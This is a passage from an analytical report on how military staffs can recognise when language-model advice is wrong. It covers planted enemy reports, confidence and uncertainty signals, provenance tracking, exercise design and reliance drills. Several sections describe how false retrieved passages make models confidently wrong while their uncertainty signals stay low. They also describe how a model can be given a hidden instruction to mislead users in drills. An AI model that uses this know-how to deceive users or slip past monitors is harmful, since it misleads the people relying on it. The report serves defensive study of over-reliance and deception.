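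The experiment used ordinary rather than planted evidence, so it does not show whether the technique helps against an enemy's deception. There is reason to doubt that it would by itself. In the earlier river-crossing example, the enemy parked radio trucks and dummy bridging equipment in a northern wood. An analyst who lists only "crossing in the north" and "crossing in the south" and follows the procedure carefully will mark the radio intercept and the photograph as evidence against the south, and so reach the answer the enemy wanted.

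The analyst needs to add another possibility to the list, that the enemy will cross in the south and stage a display in the north. The following table shows the effect of adding it, again using invented percentages. They assume that the chance of seeing bridging equipment in the wood is 80% if the enemy will cross there, 20% if it won't and is not staging anything, and 90% if it is staging a display. The last column adds a patrol that finds no stocks of fuel or ammunition nearby, which has a 30% chance if the crossing is real and a 90% chance otherwise.

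| Explanation | Before any report | After a sighting of bridges | After the patrol finds no stocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing in the north | 20% | 35% | 15% |
| No crossing in the north, and no display | 60% | 26% | 34% |
| No crossing in the north, but a display there | 20% | 39% | 51% |

If the analyst had left the display off the list, sighting the bridges would have raised the chance of a northern crossing to 50%. With the display included, the chance rises only to 35%, and a display becomes slightly more likely than a crossing. More usefully, the analyst now has a reason to send the patrol. The enemy would show bridges whether the crossing was real or staged, so seeing them doesn't help the analyst tell which it is. Looking for fuel and ammunition does help, because an enemy preparing a display has less reason to move thousands of tons of them.

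Officers should therefore be taught to ask what the staff would see if the report were planted that it would not see if the report were true. Asking only "Could this be planted?" doesn't help, because the answer is nearly always yes.

Intelligence services have made serious mistakes by asking the vaguer question. Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer, defected to the United States in 1964, and some CIA officers believed that Moscow had sent him. They were suspicious but had no test that he could have passed, because they took gaps in his story as proof that he was lying and could explain anything accurate in it as bait. The agency held him for more than three years, much of it in solitary confinement, before deciding that he was genuine.

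### Comparing the three skills

The next table shows what the studies support for each skill. "Transfer" means that people applied what they had learned to conditions that differed from the training.

| Skill | Transfer | Better discrimination | Only more distrust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing a model's known failures | Not shown for reliance on advice | Probably, where the errors share a visible feature, as with the traffic lights | Possibly, after the debugging practice, but the comparison with the untrained group was inconclusive |
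| Recognizing that a situation is unfamiliar | Yes for pilots, and for people learning tasks such as using software; untested with advice from a model | Suggested by the naval officers' agreement with an expert | No sign of it, although few studies measured it |
| Asking what would be seen if a report were planted | Not shown | Not shown; related techniques had weak or mixed results | A real danger, as with the fake-news games |

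The skeptical instruction doesn't belong in any of the rows because it taught no skill. It had almost no effect on discrimination or distrust.

The middle row has the strongest evidence of transfer, but most of that evidence is about solving an unfamiliar problem once it has become obvious. Landman's pilots could feel that something was wrong with the aircraft. A staff reading a fluent, well-cited answer may have no such feeling, and the pilot studies don't show that training would produce one. The crystal ball partly avoids this problem because people can use it even when an answer seems sound.

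If a staff had only one day for such training, it would make sense to spend an hour or two on the current model's known errors, since these cause harm every day and people can learn them quickly. The rest of the day would be better spent on varied cases in which officers aren't told what is wrong, or whether anything is. Some of the model's answers should be right, so that officers also do worse if they reject good ones.

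The question about planted reports seems worth teaching despite the thin evidence, provided officers save it for decisions an enemy would want to influence. A staff that spent five minutes asking it about each of 300 reports a day would need 25 hours, and would soon stop. Asking it only before the three decisions that commit the reserve, the bridges or the air defenses would take 15 minutes.

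## Can software give the warning instead?

An officer can't question 300 reports a day, but a program can check them all in seconds. If it could flag the few that a model is likely to get wrong, the staff could focus on those. People make better use of a program's predictions when software marks the unusual cases. For language models, though, the available warning signals tend to weaken as conditions move away from those of the exercise, and a well-planted report may not trigger any of them.

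### A warning that helped

In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues studied how people correct a program's predictions. People should make larger corrections when a case is unlike the program's training data, because the program is more likely to err there. The researchers expected people's corrections to be too similar in size for ordinary and unusual cases.

Suppose a program predicts convoy times that are one hour too short on dry roads and nine hours too short in deep snow, which its training data did not include. If half the trips are in snow, an officer who adds five hours to every prediction corrects the average error, but each prediction is then four hours off.

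Online participants made this mistake. Those who faced a mix of ordinary and unusual cases ended up 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than those who faced only one kind.

In a second experiment, a warning told participants when a case had values outside the training data. This cut their distance from the best prediction by an average of 35%. An "endorsement," which told them when a case was ordinary, cut it by 28%, and the two together cut it by 49%. The endorsement added to the warning's effect even though someone who gets a warning on every unusual case can, in principle, work out that the rest are ordinary. This suggests that people don't make full use of a warning's absence.

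The messages only partly solved the problem. If the 49% reduction applied to the first experiment's participants, they would still be 24% to 41% further from the best prediction than people who faced only one kind of case.

A third experiment used what *Warnings and Endorsements* calls "fringeliers," cases with values only slightly outside the training range, and the messages still helped. This is encouraging because an enemy's new method may differ only a little from the old one.

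Research on image classifiers suggests the same. An ordinary classifier assigns every picture to a category it has learned, so it may confidently label a squirrel as a cat. Harris and colleagues cite earlier work in which people did better and decided faster with a program that gave unfamiliar pictures low confidence. Their own experiment, described earlier, suggested that people may also become complacent once a program flags unfamiliar cases for them.

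### Why language models are harder

When a program predicts convoy times from temperature and distance, software can look up the range of each in the program's training data. If the coldest trip was at −5°C and today is −20°C, the warning is easy to write.

Nobody can do this for a leading language model. Its training text is vast, and developers mostly don't disclose what it contains. Even with the full text, there would be no simple range to compare a report with, because unusual wording is not the same as an unusual situation. A check on wording could flag a lieutenant's misspelled note about a routine fuel delivery but pass an ordinarily worded report of bridging equipment parked as a decoy.

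Researchers have therefore looked for indirect signs of trouble, mostly in how the model produces its answer.

### Token probabilities

Software can record the probability the model gave each token (fragment of text) it wrote, then average those probabilities. In "the enemy will cross in the north," a probability of 95% for "north" means the model had no serious alternative, while 40% means it could easily have written something else.

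*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) explains that many sentences can express the same meaning, so a low average probability may reflect a choice between phrasings rather than doubt about the facts.

The average can also be high for a bad reason. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift*, trained small language models to pull the names of people, organizations and places out of company filings, then tested them on filings, financial news and general tweets. They judged each confidence signal by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC measures for software roughly what d' measures for a person. It is 1 for a signal that is always higher for right answers and 0.5 for a random signal.

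The average probability of the whole answer scored 0.84 on filings, 0.66 on news and 0.63 on tweets. The models wrote their answers in a fixed format, and the likely explanation is that its brackets and labels had probabilities near 100% whatever the input. A military order also has many headings and stock phrases, which would get high probabilities even if the paragraph about the enemy were wrong.

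Averaging only over the names gave better scores of 0.80, 0.69 and 0.72. Software for a staff should therefore use only the few words on the page that matter to the decision, such as "north."

Zheng and colleagues also tried acting only on the answers with the highest confidence. On company filings, keeping the most confident 40% of sentences cut the share with an error from 34% to below 2%. On tweets, about 95% of sentences contained an error, and no signal could pick out a usefully large group of error-free sentences. The models were tiny, and tweets differ greatly from company filings. But a staff that tested such a filter only in an exercise would see a result like the 2% and have good reason to trust the filter, even though it could fail in war.

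### Disagreement between repeated answers

Software can also ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it picks each token. If the answers differ in meaning, the model is probably uncertain. Semantic entropy measures how much the meanings vary, and *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) describes how to calculate it.

Suppose the software asks ten times where the enemy will cross. A second, smaller model compares the answers in pairs and groups any two that imply each other, so "expect a northern crossing" joins "the enemy will cross in the north." The software then works out each group's share of the answers, p, and computes

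H = −Σ p log p

where Σ means adding up over the groups. If five answers favor the north, three the south and two no crossing at all, H is about 1.03, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three groups. If all ten favor the north, H is 0.

Grouping answers by meaning removes the problem with phrasing, but a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times also scores 0. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* suggests that token probabilities could in principle catch this if the model gave its repeated answer a low probability.

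In Zheng and colleagues' tests, agreement matched the models' accuracy much better than token probabilities did. On news and tweets, however, token probabilities were the better match among the names with the highest agreement, because the models could be consistently wrong. Generating five extra answers also took the total computing to about six times that of a single answer, which could matter on a local computer in the field.

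*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports better results for a confidence score based on agreement. When the test questions were in different languages from those used to set up the score, its average error was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities. It also did best when the subject of the questions changed. But translating a math problem doesn't change its answer, so the language test is more like a familiar report in a strange format than a new enemy tactic.

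### Stated confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is. Users can do this in any chat window, even though many commercial services don't give them the token probabilities.

She, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most*, tested it and the other signals on medical questions to see whether software could use a model's confidence to decide when to look up documents. Their main model, Qwen2.5-32B, answered 72% of questions from the US medical licensing exam correctly, and its token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.78. On specialist questions it got 15% right, compared with 10% for guessing, and the AUROC fell to 0.51.

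Documents raised accuracy by only 2 points on the exam questions but by 11 on the specialist ones. The confidence signal therefore worked only on the exam questions, where documents helped little. On a sample of 200 specialist questions, choosing at random which ones to look up gave better results than choosing by token probabilities, agreement between answers or stated confidence.

She and colleagues then asked five newer and much larger models to state their confidence:

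| Model | Right on exam questions | Right on specialist questions | AUROC on exam questions | AUROC on specialist questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 95% | 58% | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95% | 45% | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 87% | 31% | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96% | 41% | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 91% | 31% | 0.46 | 0.49 |

All five models were far more accurate than the older one. For three of them, stated confidence was a good guide to whether an answer was correct on the exam but a poor one on the specialist questions. For the other two, it was close to useless on both. A staff could not have predicted this from the models' accuracy, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the best exam score.

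The specialist questions were less familiar, but they were also harder and had ten options instead of four, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole drop. The paper's figures for one signal on the specialist test range from 0.39 to 0.51, depending on the sample and the table. The safer conclusion is that the signals were uninformative, not that high confidence was a sign of error.

Developers can train a model to state its confidence more accurately. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), a small Llama model initially stated confidence above 50% on 85% of its wrong answers in one set of questions and 92% in another. After training, the figures were 13% and 4%. A model that is wrong about two-thirds of the time could get much of this improvement by lowering its confidence on every answer. But the paper also reports signs inside the model that its confidence followed the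 difference between right and wrong answers more closely after training.

Some of this improvement can carry over to new material. In *CALIBER* (2026), models trained on math problems also became more accurate in their confidence on science and trivia questions, though the paper says calibration on unfamiliar questions "remains challenging."

Combining signals may help, because they don't all measure the same thing. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared them in 16 settings. Stated confidence rose with token probabilities in 15, but its link with an entropy measure was weaker and often in the wrong direction. When two signals disagree, a staff at least has a reason to look more closely.

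### Distance from the exercise

A staff can check whether today's reports resemble the ones in its exercises without having the model's training text. It can keep the exercise documents as a reference set. Software turns each document into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts on similar subjects get similar numbers. It then measures how far each new report is from the closest documents in the set and flags any report beyond a chosen distance.

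She and colleagues tried a related method, training a program to tell exam questions from specialist ones by their embeddings. The program detected the change, but when they used its output to correct the model's confidence, the AUROC on specialist questions stayed at 0.50. All the specialist questions looked about equally unfamiliar, so the measure couldn't be used to predict which ones the model would get wrong.

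It still helps a staff a good deal to know that conditions have changed, because, as the worked example of cue validity showed, it can't tell which conditions it is in from how often a cue appears. If this week's reports lie much further from the exercise set than last week's did, officers have a reason to stop trusting the habits they learned in the exercise. Zheng et al. recommend checking for a severe shift first and only then using confidence scores on single answers, although they leave the first step for later research. She et al. recommend using a model's confidence only on subjects where somebody has tested it, and looking things up by default everywhere else.

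Flags on single reports could also save time, even if many are false alarms. In an invented example, 15 of 300 reports in a day describe something new, and the software flags 9 of them along with 28 ordinary ones. Only a quarter of the flags are useful, but checking all 37 at five minutes each takes about three hours, compared with 25 hours for all 300. The software misses the other six new reports. There seems to be no published test of such a check on military reports.

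### When the confidence score is wrong

A confidence score on a screen is another reliance cue, and its validity can change like that of any other. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested how misleading scores affect people. Their 184 participants answered each of 20 logic puzzles alone, then saw advice that supposedly came from an AI, labeled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer.

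The researchers had scripted the advice to be right on ten of the 20 puzzles. The confidence labels were well calibrated on eight puzzles, where right advice was labelled high or wrong advice low. They were badly calibrated on seven, where right advice was labelled low or wrong advice high. The remaining five had medium labels.

| Result | Well calibrated | Badly calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy from the advice | 20 points | 2 points |
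| Appropriate reliance, by the researchers' measure | 47% | 25% |
| Tendency to give up a right answer for wrong advice | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Tendency to keep a wrong answer despite right advice | 0.54 | 6.29 |
| Average rating of the advice's usefulness, from 1 to 4 | 2.21 | 2.09 |

The two tendencies are odds ratios, and a value above 1 means participants made the mistake more often than they avoided it. Bad calibration made both mistakes more common, especially the rejection of good advice. When correct advice came with a low label, most participants who had started with a wrong answer kept it.

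Participants rated badly calibrated advice only slightly less useful than well-calibrated advice, but they gave advice labeled high-confidence an average of 2.48 and advice labeled low-confidence 1.87. Their ratings depended much more on how sure the advice sounded than on whether that confidence was justified. A staff might therefore have few complaints if its confidence scores stopped working.

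The experiment exaggerates the likely harm in one respect, because its bad labels were exactly backward, whereas the signals in She and colleagues' tests mostly became uninformative. The puzzles also came in a fixed order, and the good and bad labels were on different puzzles, so some of the gap may come from the puzzles themselves.

### Why a planted report gets through

Token probabilities, repeated answers and stated confidence all measure how certain the model is of its answer, given the documents it has. If they are false but consistent with each other, all three signals can correctly show that the model has little doubt about the answer the documents support. Distance from the exercise set measures how unusual a document looks, and an enemy who wants a staff to believe a report has good reason to make it look ordinary.

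Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, measured part of this effect. They had a language model rewrite the supporting passages for 3,000 questions to include plausible falsehoods. Three small open models then answered each question 15 times. Given the false passages, the models often answered a question wrong nearly every time. They had mostly answered some of these questions correctly without any passage, and their measured uncertainty stayed low even when the false passage made their answers wrong. When the researchers told one model that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 US election, it named him as president, and its scores for those words were higher than for its earlier answer.

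False passages can also make a model's wrong answers sound more confident. Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, gave two models passages about common misconceptions and rated by hand, from 0 to 2, how assertive their wrong answers sounded. Wrong answers based on three false passages scored about 1.6 points higher than wrong answers based on genuine ones. The false passages also made GPT-4o abandon 57% of the answers it had got right without documents. But genuine Wikipedia passages made it abandon 38%, so falsehood explains only part of the effect. The test used only 100 questions and older models.

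The next table applies the four signals to two invented files. In one, honest observers disagree about where the enemy will cross. The other is the file from the earlier example, with a staged headquarters and dummy bridges in the northern wood. The entries are predictions based on how the signals work.

| Signal | Honest but contradictory reports | Planted reports that agree |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability of "north" | Probably low | High |
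| Ten repeated answers | Probably split | All "north" |
| Stated confidence | Perhaps "moderate" | "High," with citations |
| Distance from exercise documents | Small, unless the wording is odd | Small |

So the software is more likely to warn about the honest file. It may also help against an enemy who tries to cause confusion, because contradictory false reports should split the answers. But an enemy could wear the staff down by sending enough contradictions to keep the warning on until somebody turns it off.

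Endorsements need particular care for the same reason. They helped in the experiment on predictions, but a green mark on a planted report would make the report more convincing. A headquarters could keep most of the benefit by wording the mark narrowly, for example as "resembles exercise reports; nobody has verified the content."

Signals from deeper inside a model may do better. Zhou and colleagues trained a small program to read a model's internal numbers while the model wrote, and it predicted unreliable answers more accurately than the direct measures of uncertainty. But those false passages contradicted facts the models had often learned in training, which gave the program some conflict to detect. A planted report about last night's bridges would not create that conflict. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which commercial providers rarely give.

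### Tracing reports to their source

Provenance is the record of where a piece of information came from and what was done to it. Software that tracks provenance can warn about problems with the evidence, regardless of how sure the model is.

Suppose a patrol reports at 6:10 that it can hear tank engines behind a village. The software numbers this report P-31 and attaches that number to everything that draws on the report. A language model puts the report in the morning summary. An analyst uses the summary to estimate the enemy's fuel needs. A neighboring headquarters reads the estimate and marks a tank company on its map. At noon an officer asks whether there are tanks behind the village, and the model answers yes and cites the summary, the estimate and the map.

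The software traces each product back to its source and displays a line under the answer: "Three products, one observation: P-31, patrol, 6:10, heard but not seen." The officer now knows that the agreement between the products adds no evidence, that the information is six hours old, and that nobody has seen a tank. If the patrol later finds it was wrong, the software can list every product that needs correcting.

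This method only counts and follows links, so new tactics and unfamiliar wording don't weaken it. But the links break easily. Someone may retype a sentence without its number, or a model may merge five reports into one line and attach the wrong source. Eurasia Review argues that labels should survive summaries, exports and exchanges between national systems, and that software should not quietly upgrade a report to verified when its origin has been lost. The proposal includes no results from a working system.

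A harder problem arises when the original report is false. If the engine noise came from a loudspeaker, as it did in some American deceptions in 1944, the software will correctly trace all three products to a patrol that honestly reported what it heard. In the northern wood, it would correctly trace the radio intercept and the photograph to two different sensors and count two origins, even though one enemy staff had arranged both. Officers should therefore treat the number of origins as an upper limit on the number of independent pieces of evidence they have.

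## How can exercises prepare staff for novelty and deception?

An exercise could include the fake headquarters and dummy bridges in the northern wood, and the control staff could show the officers the same evening how they were misled. Most exercises would have to change to allow this, and some of the changes conflict with other things armies want from exercises.

### What to change

The first change is to let the opposing team falsify what the model reads. The team could show dummy equipment to the drones, leave forged orders for patrols to find, and add pages to the exercise's version of the web. It would not alter the model itself, so that any errors are the model's real responses to deception. The control staff would log each false item and every summary or map it reached.

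The control staff should also degrade the headquarters' information without warning. They might delete an engineer's report, freeze a target database for twelve hours, or switch the headquarters to a smaller local model. On some days they should do none of these things, so that officers can't assume something is wrong.

The enemy also needs unscripted tactics. Someone outside the scripting team could invent a new use for equipment already in the scenario, such as parking bridging equipment as a decoy, and tell only the opposing commander and the umpires.

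The last change is to the review afterward, which should show which cue misled whom. Officers would have to write down their reasons when they decide, since people who already know the answer tend to remember having had doubts. An invented record for the northern wood might look like this:

| Officer | Decision | Reason written at the time | What the review shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Expected a northern crossing | Two sensors agreed | The enemy had staged both sightings |
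| Plans | Expected a northern crossing | It matched the plans officer's own estimate | The enemy had overheard that estimate on the radio |
| Engineer | Doubted it | Nobody had reported fuel stocks there | Nobody had looked for any |

The engineer was right for a poor reason, and a review that recorded only decisions would have praised it.

An experiment with programmers suggests what else to record. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made a visible check fail, and sometimes had a defect that passed every visible check. Participants readily caught the defects that made a check fail, but they often missed the others while feeling highly confident.

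Some of those who missed the defect made only general checks, some never ran a test that could have exposed it, and some saw evidence of it and misread it. These failures need different lessons, so a review should find out which one occurred. Most planted errors should also give no obvious sign that something is wrong, because an exercise full of obvious errors would teach officers that errors are easy to see.

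### Reliance drills

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes a simpler method, the reliance drill, which changes the model's output instead of its input. An investigator secretly adds mistakes to the help that people get from an AI system. People who report the mistakes pass. The investigator stops those who don't and flags them as possibly over-reliant. The paper defines over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem the person would have solved better alone.

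An investigator can edit answers by hand or give the model a hidden instruction to mislead. OpenAI's small GPT-4o Mini model usually answered a question about a heart sound correctly, but when given such an instruction, it attributed the sound to the wrong disorder and gave a convincing reason.

Hunter and colleagues propose five steps. The organization decides what kind of mistake to plant, assesses the risk, runs the drill, checks for harm, and then corrects over-reliance, first with a warning and then with a course if the warning fails. They suggest planting an error in perhaps one in a thousand of the emails to patients that doctors draft with AI, and using software to stop the flawed emails from going out. They would confine military drills to a training environment and make them long, because vigilance fades over time. The errors would range from slightly overstating a harmless signal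 to mistakes that could kill people.

Hunter and colleagues describe no trial of the method, and there seems to be no later one. They propose an experiment in which at least 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 difficult questions in an hour. One group would work without AI and two would work with it. One of the AI groups would also get deliberately wrong advice on one or two unscored questions, followed by feedback. The experiment would test whether a drill reduces over-reliance on similar questions, but not whether it helps people spot unfamiliar kinds of error.

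The drills have a weakness as preparation for deception. Operators in the military version are supposed to find mistakes by comparing the AI's conclusions with other available data. This works when the model has contradicted its sources, but not when the sources themselves are planted, because the model's answer then agrees with them. An officer could pass every drill and still believe planted reports of a northern crossing.

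The other weakness is the scoring, because someone who reports every answer as wrong will pass. Hunter and colleagues recognize that people may become too skeptical and want debriefings to guard against this, but the basic drill doesn't measure it. They also warn that drills could make people anxious or drive them to unmonitored chatbots.

Reliance drills are modeled on simulated phishing emails, and phishing training achieved little in the large hospital trial. The drills may therefore be less useful for teaching staff to check a model's advice better than for finding out how much they check it, which an army would still benefit from knowing.

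### Millennium Challenge 2002

Giving the opposing team more freedom can wreck an exercise's other plans. The best-known example is Millennium Challenge, which US Joint Forces Command held from July 24 to August 15, 2002. It involved about 13,500 service members and cost $250 million. The American side, called Blue, was testing new ways of fighting, including operational net assessment. *Millennium Challenge Part Of 'Transformation Journey,' General Says* (Gilmore, 2002) describes this as analysis of an enemy's political, military, economic and social situation. Blue's staff accessed this analysis through a shared database.

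Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded Red, the enemy force. He sent sensitive orders by courier and had airfield towers signal with lights, so Blue had little to intercept. When he concluded that Blue was about to attack, he struck first, partly from commercial ships. The National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024) says he defeated the simulated naval force in ten minutes.

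The organizers put most of the fleet back. In his report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), Van Riper writes that they counted only four ships as destroyed, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. A retired naval officer who assessed the damage had judged the losses far worse. According to the report, the organizers based their count on the minimum number of ships Blue needed to continue the exercise.

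Van Riper also complained about what happened next. From July 29, the exercise director gave orders to Red's forces without going through him. Controllers told Red to switch on air-defense radars so that Blue could find and bomb them. When Blue couldn't gather enough force to attack four defended islands, controllers had Red's troops surrender on two. Blue's sensors never found Red's commander, so controllers gave Blue his location each day until his scheduled death.

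The organizers had a reasonable case too. Gen. William Kernan, who led Joint Forces Command, said Red was "free-thinking" but that time limits sometimes forced the organizers to interfere. *IX. How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* (2006), a blog post that quotes them at length, explains that the real ships taking part had to stay in narrow lanes near the coast. The simulation therefore put the whole fleet closer to shore than the Navy would normally sail. The fleet also couldn't use its simulated defenses, because they had started firing at airliners, merchant ships and Blue's own forces.

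Gen. Peter Pace, vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that if the fleet had stayed sunk, it would have had nothing to do for the remaining 13 days. Kernan said that many of Van Riper's points were valid for an exercise, but that Millennium Challenge was an experiment whose objectives required certain events to happen.

Bringing back the ships was sensible, since thousands of people had come to practice other things. Drawing conclusions from the scripted part is harder to defend. At a review on August 1, Blue's commander cited a planned special-operations raid as evidence that operational net assessment worked. According to Van Riper, the information for the raid had come from a cell in the control staff, and the organizers linked it to the database afterward. If he is right, officers at that review were learning to trust a tool because of work that people had done.

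Another, better lesson comes from the database's July 15 assessment that Red's flights over water were training for a coordinated missile attack on an important American ship. Red rehearsed its attack on July 26 with about two-thirds of the planned aircraft, and Van Riper saw no reaction from Blue. Egypt used exercises in a similar way in 1973. But Maj. Gen. Dean Cash, another of the organizers, blamed a fault in the simulation, saying that Blue's commander knew a first strike was coming and the naval staff did not. The two accounts lead to different lessons, one about misreading a warning and the other about failing to pass it on.

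An exercise can have both a free opponent and a schedule if it runs the free and scripted parts separately. For the first two days, say, Red could do anything within its means, and the umpires would record the result before resetting the forces. The scripted part would follow, and nobody would count its results as evidence about a tool or a staff's judgment. The record should also go promptly to the units that need it. Van Riper's report reached the public eleven years after a researcher requested it, following reviews by five agencies.

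### A test of transfer

Even a well-run exercise may teach officers to spot only the tricks it contains. Varied practice helped pilots handle a failure they hadn't rehearsed, but an army would need to test whether it also helps officers spot unfamiliar deception. It could train them on some kinds of deception and test them on a kind they have never seen.

The deceptions used in training and testing should differ in the cue they exploit, as well as in their subject. Training might use forged documents and staged sightings, which exploit trust in citations and in agreement between reports. The test could then exploit trust in a source's past accuracy, with an enemy radio operator whose messages are true for three days and false on the fourth. If the test only replaced a forged order about fuel with one about bridges, it would mostly measure memory of the training.

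Three groups would face the same files. The first would take the deception course and use a model, the second would take an ordinary course of the same length and use the model, and the third would take the ordinary course and work without the model. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of the deception training, and comparing the second and third would show whether the model helps. Because the third group has no advice to accept, the researchers would also have to score everyone's final decisions.

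The files must include honest cases, in which the evidence is true and the model is right. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts meant to make people think harder about AI-written plans and drafts, only some of which contained errors. Participants judged the flawed ones more accurately than the sound ones, so a score based only on flawed work would have overstated their overall accuracy.

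The next table uses invented figures to show how honest cases would help an army tell four courses apart. The last column gives d' for the new kind of deception.

| Group | Wrong advice accepted, practiced kinds | Wrong advice accepted, new kind | Right advice accepted | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary course | 60% | 60% | 90% | 1.03 |
| Course that teaches particular tricks | 25% | 60% | 90% | 1.03 |
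| Course that teaches distrust | 40% | 40% | 65% | 0.64 |
| Course that teaches discrimination | 30% | 40% | 88% | 1.43 |

The second course would look best if the army tested officers only on what it had taught them. Officers from the third and fourth courses do equally well on the new deception, but one of those courses has made them worse at telling right advice from wrong, which shows up only in the cases without deception.

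One new kind of deception could be unusually easy or hard, so the researchers should vary which kind officers train on and which they face later. Some officers would train on forgeries and then face the radio operator, and others would do the reverse.

### How many people it takes

Suppose the researchers want to detect a fall in accepted wrong advice from 60% to 40%. They accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size. If each person makes one judgment, the standard formula for the number of people in each group is

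n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is 0.6, p₂ is 0.4 and p is their average, 0.5. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and the 80%. The part in brackets comes to about 1.97. Its square is 3.88, and dividing by 0.04 gives 97 people per group, or 291 for all three.

Detecting a smaller effect takes many more people. A fall from 60% to 50% would take 388 per group. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% in how often staff accept right advice in honest cases would take 199 per group. A trial with 97 people per group and one honest case each might therefore show that a course works but miss the harm it does.

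Asking each person for several judgments reduces the number of people needed. But ten judgments from one person provide less information than one each from ten people, because someone who accepts one false report is likely to accept others. If the correlation between a person's judgments is 0.2, asking for ten judgments each would reduce the number of people needed from 97 to about 28.

Officers who decide together count as one judgment. If each staff makes one decision, the researchers would need 97 staffs in each group, more than any army is likely to provide. It makes more sense to test individuals on short files, where the numbers are manageable, and use full exercises to study how a headquarters spreads or stops a false report.

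### What realistic deception costs

Errors planted in an exercise have to be common enough to practice on, but officers may then expect as many in war. Suppose wrong answers are three times as likely as right ones to be based on a report that doesn't give a time. If half the answers in a drill are wrong, an answer based on such a report is wrong 75% of the time, so it makes sense to reject it. If only one answer in 20 is wrong in war, an answer based on such a report is wrong about 14% of the time. An officer who kept rejecting these answers would throw away about six good ones for each bad one.

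If trainers planted errors as rarely as they might occur in war, officers would get little practice at spotting them. At a rate of one in a thousand answers, an officer who reads 20 answers a day would meet a planted error about every 50 days. Nobody knows the right rate for war either, since it depends on the enemy. Trainers could plant many errors in short practice sessions and tell officers they are doing so. In longer exercises, they could vary the rate from day to day so that officers learn to estimate it.

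Trainees may also learn the exercise writers' habits. If false reports always arrive on the second morning, or always concern bridges, trainees will spot them without learning anything about deception. An easy way to check for this is to show the messages to people who know nothing about the scenario and ask which ones are false. If they do better than chance, the writers have left clues. Different people should write the training and the test.

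AI may make this problem worse. Eurasia Review reports that NATO personnel used an AI-enabled environment to develop exercise material at a scripting event in September 2026. If similar models write the enemy's plan and advise the staff, the advice could be unusually good in the exercise because both models tend to produce the same familiar tactics.

Realistic deception in exercises can also give away secrets. Showing officers how to fool a radar reveals its weakness to everyone present, and an enemy who learns which checks officers are taught to use against fakes will know what to fake next. Armies can teach from historical cases and keep their best methods for small classified sessions, but then most officers will never practice against those methods.

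The false material also needs to stay inside the exercise. Eurasia Review suggests giving training software credentials that expire and cannot authorize real operations, then removing an exercise label or replaying an old briefing to see what gets through. Separating training systems from real ones would also help the opposing team. In Millennium Challenge, the simulation was linked to real-world systems, so the opposing team, Red, could fire its ballistic missiles only at certain times and had to give notice first.

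### What armed forces had tried by late 2026

Armed forces were using AI in larger exercises by late 2026. In October, the US Army reported that its III Armored Corps had tried AI planning tools with British and Polish partners, according to Eurasia Review. Australia had opened a center for long virtual naval war games. The rules of engagement changed partway through the US Air Force's later DASH sprint, a step toward exercises with unannounced changes.

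The public accounts of these events don't describe an opposing team falsifying a language model's inputs, and they don't report how often staff accepted wrong advice, though armies may well do more than they publish.

CSET recommends training the people who operate AI decision-support systems, with formal examinations for those involved in lethal operations, and certifying units regularly. These proposals don't show what any service already requires. Daniels wrote in August 2026 that the technology was advancing faster than the training and testing that service members need in order to trust it. He recommends testing AI against battlefield conditions that were absent from its training, and preparing people to use it with "earned confidence rather than reflexive doubt."

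Any examination should include the honest cases and the unfamiliar deception described above. Certifying that an officer knows the model's limits would be much easier, but it would provide little evidence of whether the officer can tell when the model is wrong.

### Relearning during a war

Officers will have to revise what they learn in exercises once they see how the model performs in the war. Pfaff argues that staffs should reassess in each decision cycle whether people and software together still fit their surroundings. For reliance cues, staffs could do this with a simple log. When officers act on an answer, they would record its subject and the cues that made it convincing, and later add whether it was right and how they know.

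Getting enough confirmed outcomes is difficult. If a staff waits for them to come in, most will be about roads and bridges, so it should pick a few of the model's answers at random each day and send someone to check whether they were right. At three a day, it would have 20 results within a week.

In the earlier worked example, the cue was a confident answer citing two agreeing reports, and such answers were right 97% of the time in the exercise. If that rate still held, staff would see three or more wrong answers in 20 only about 2% of the time. If it had fallen to 67%, as in the novelty example, they would see three or more about 98% of the time. Three or more wrong answers in 20 are therefore a good signal to stop relying on the cue.

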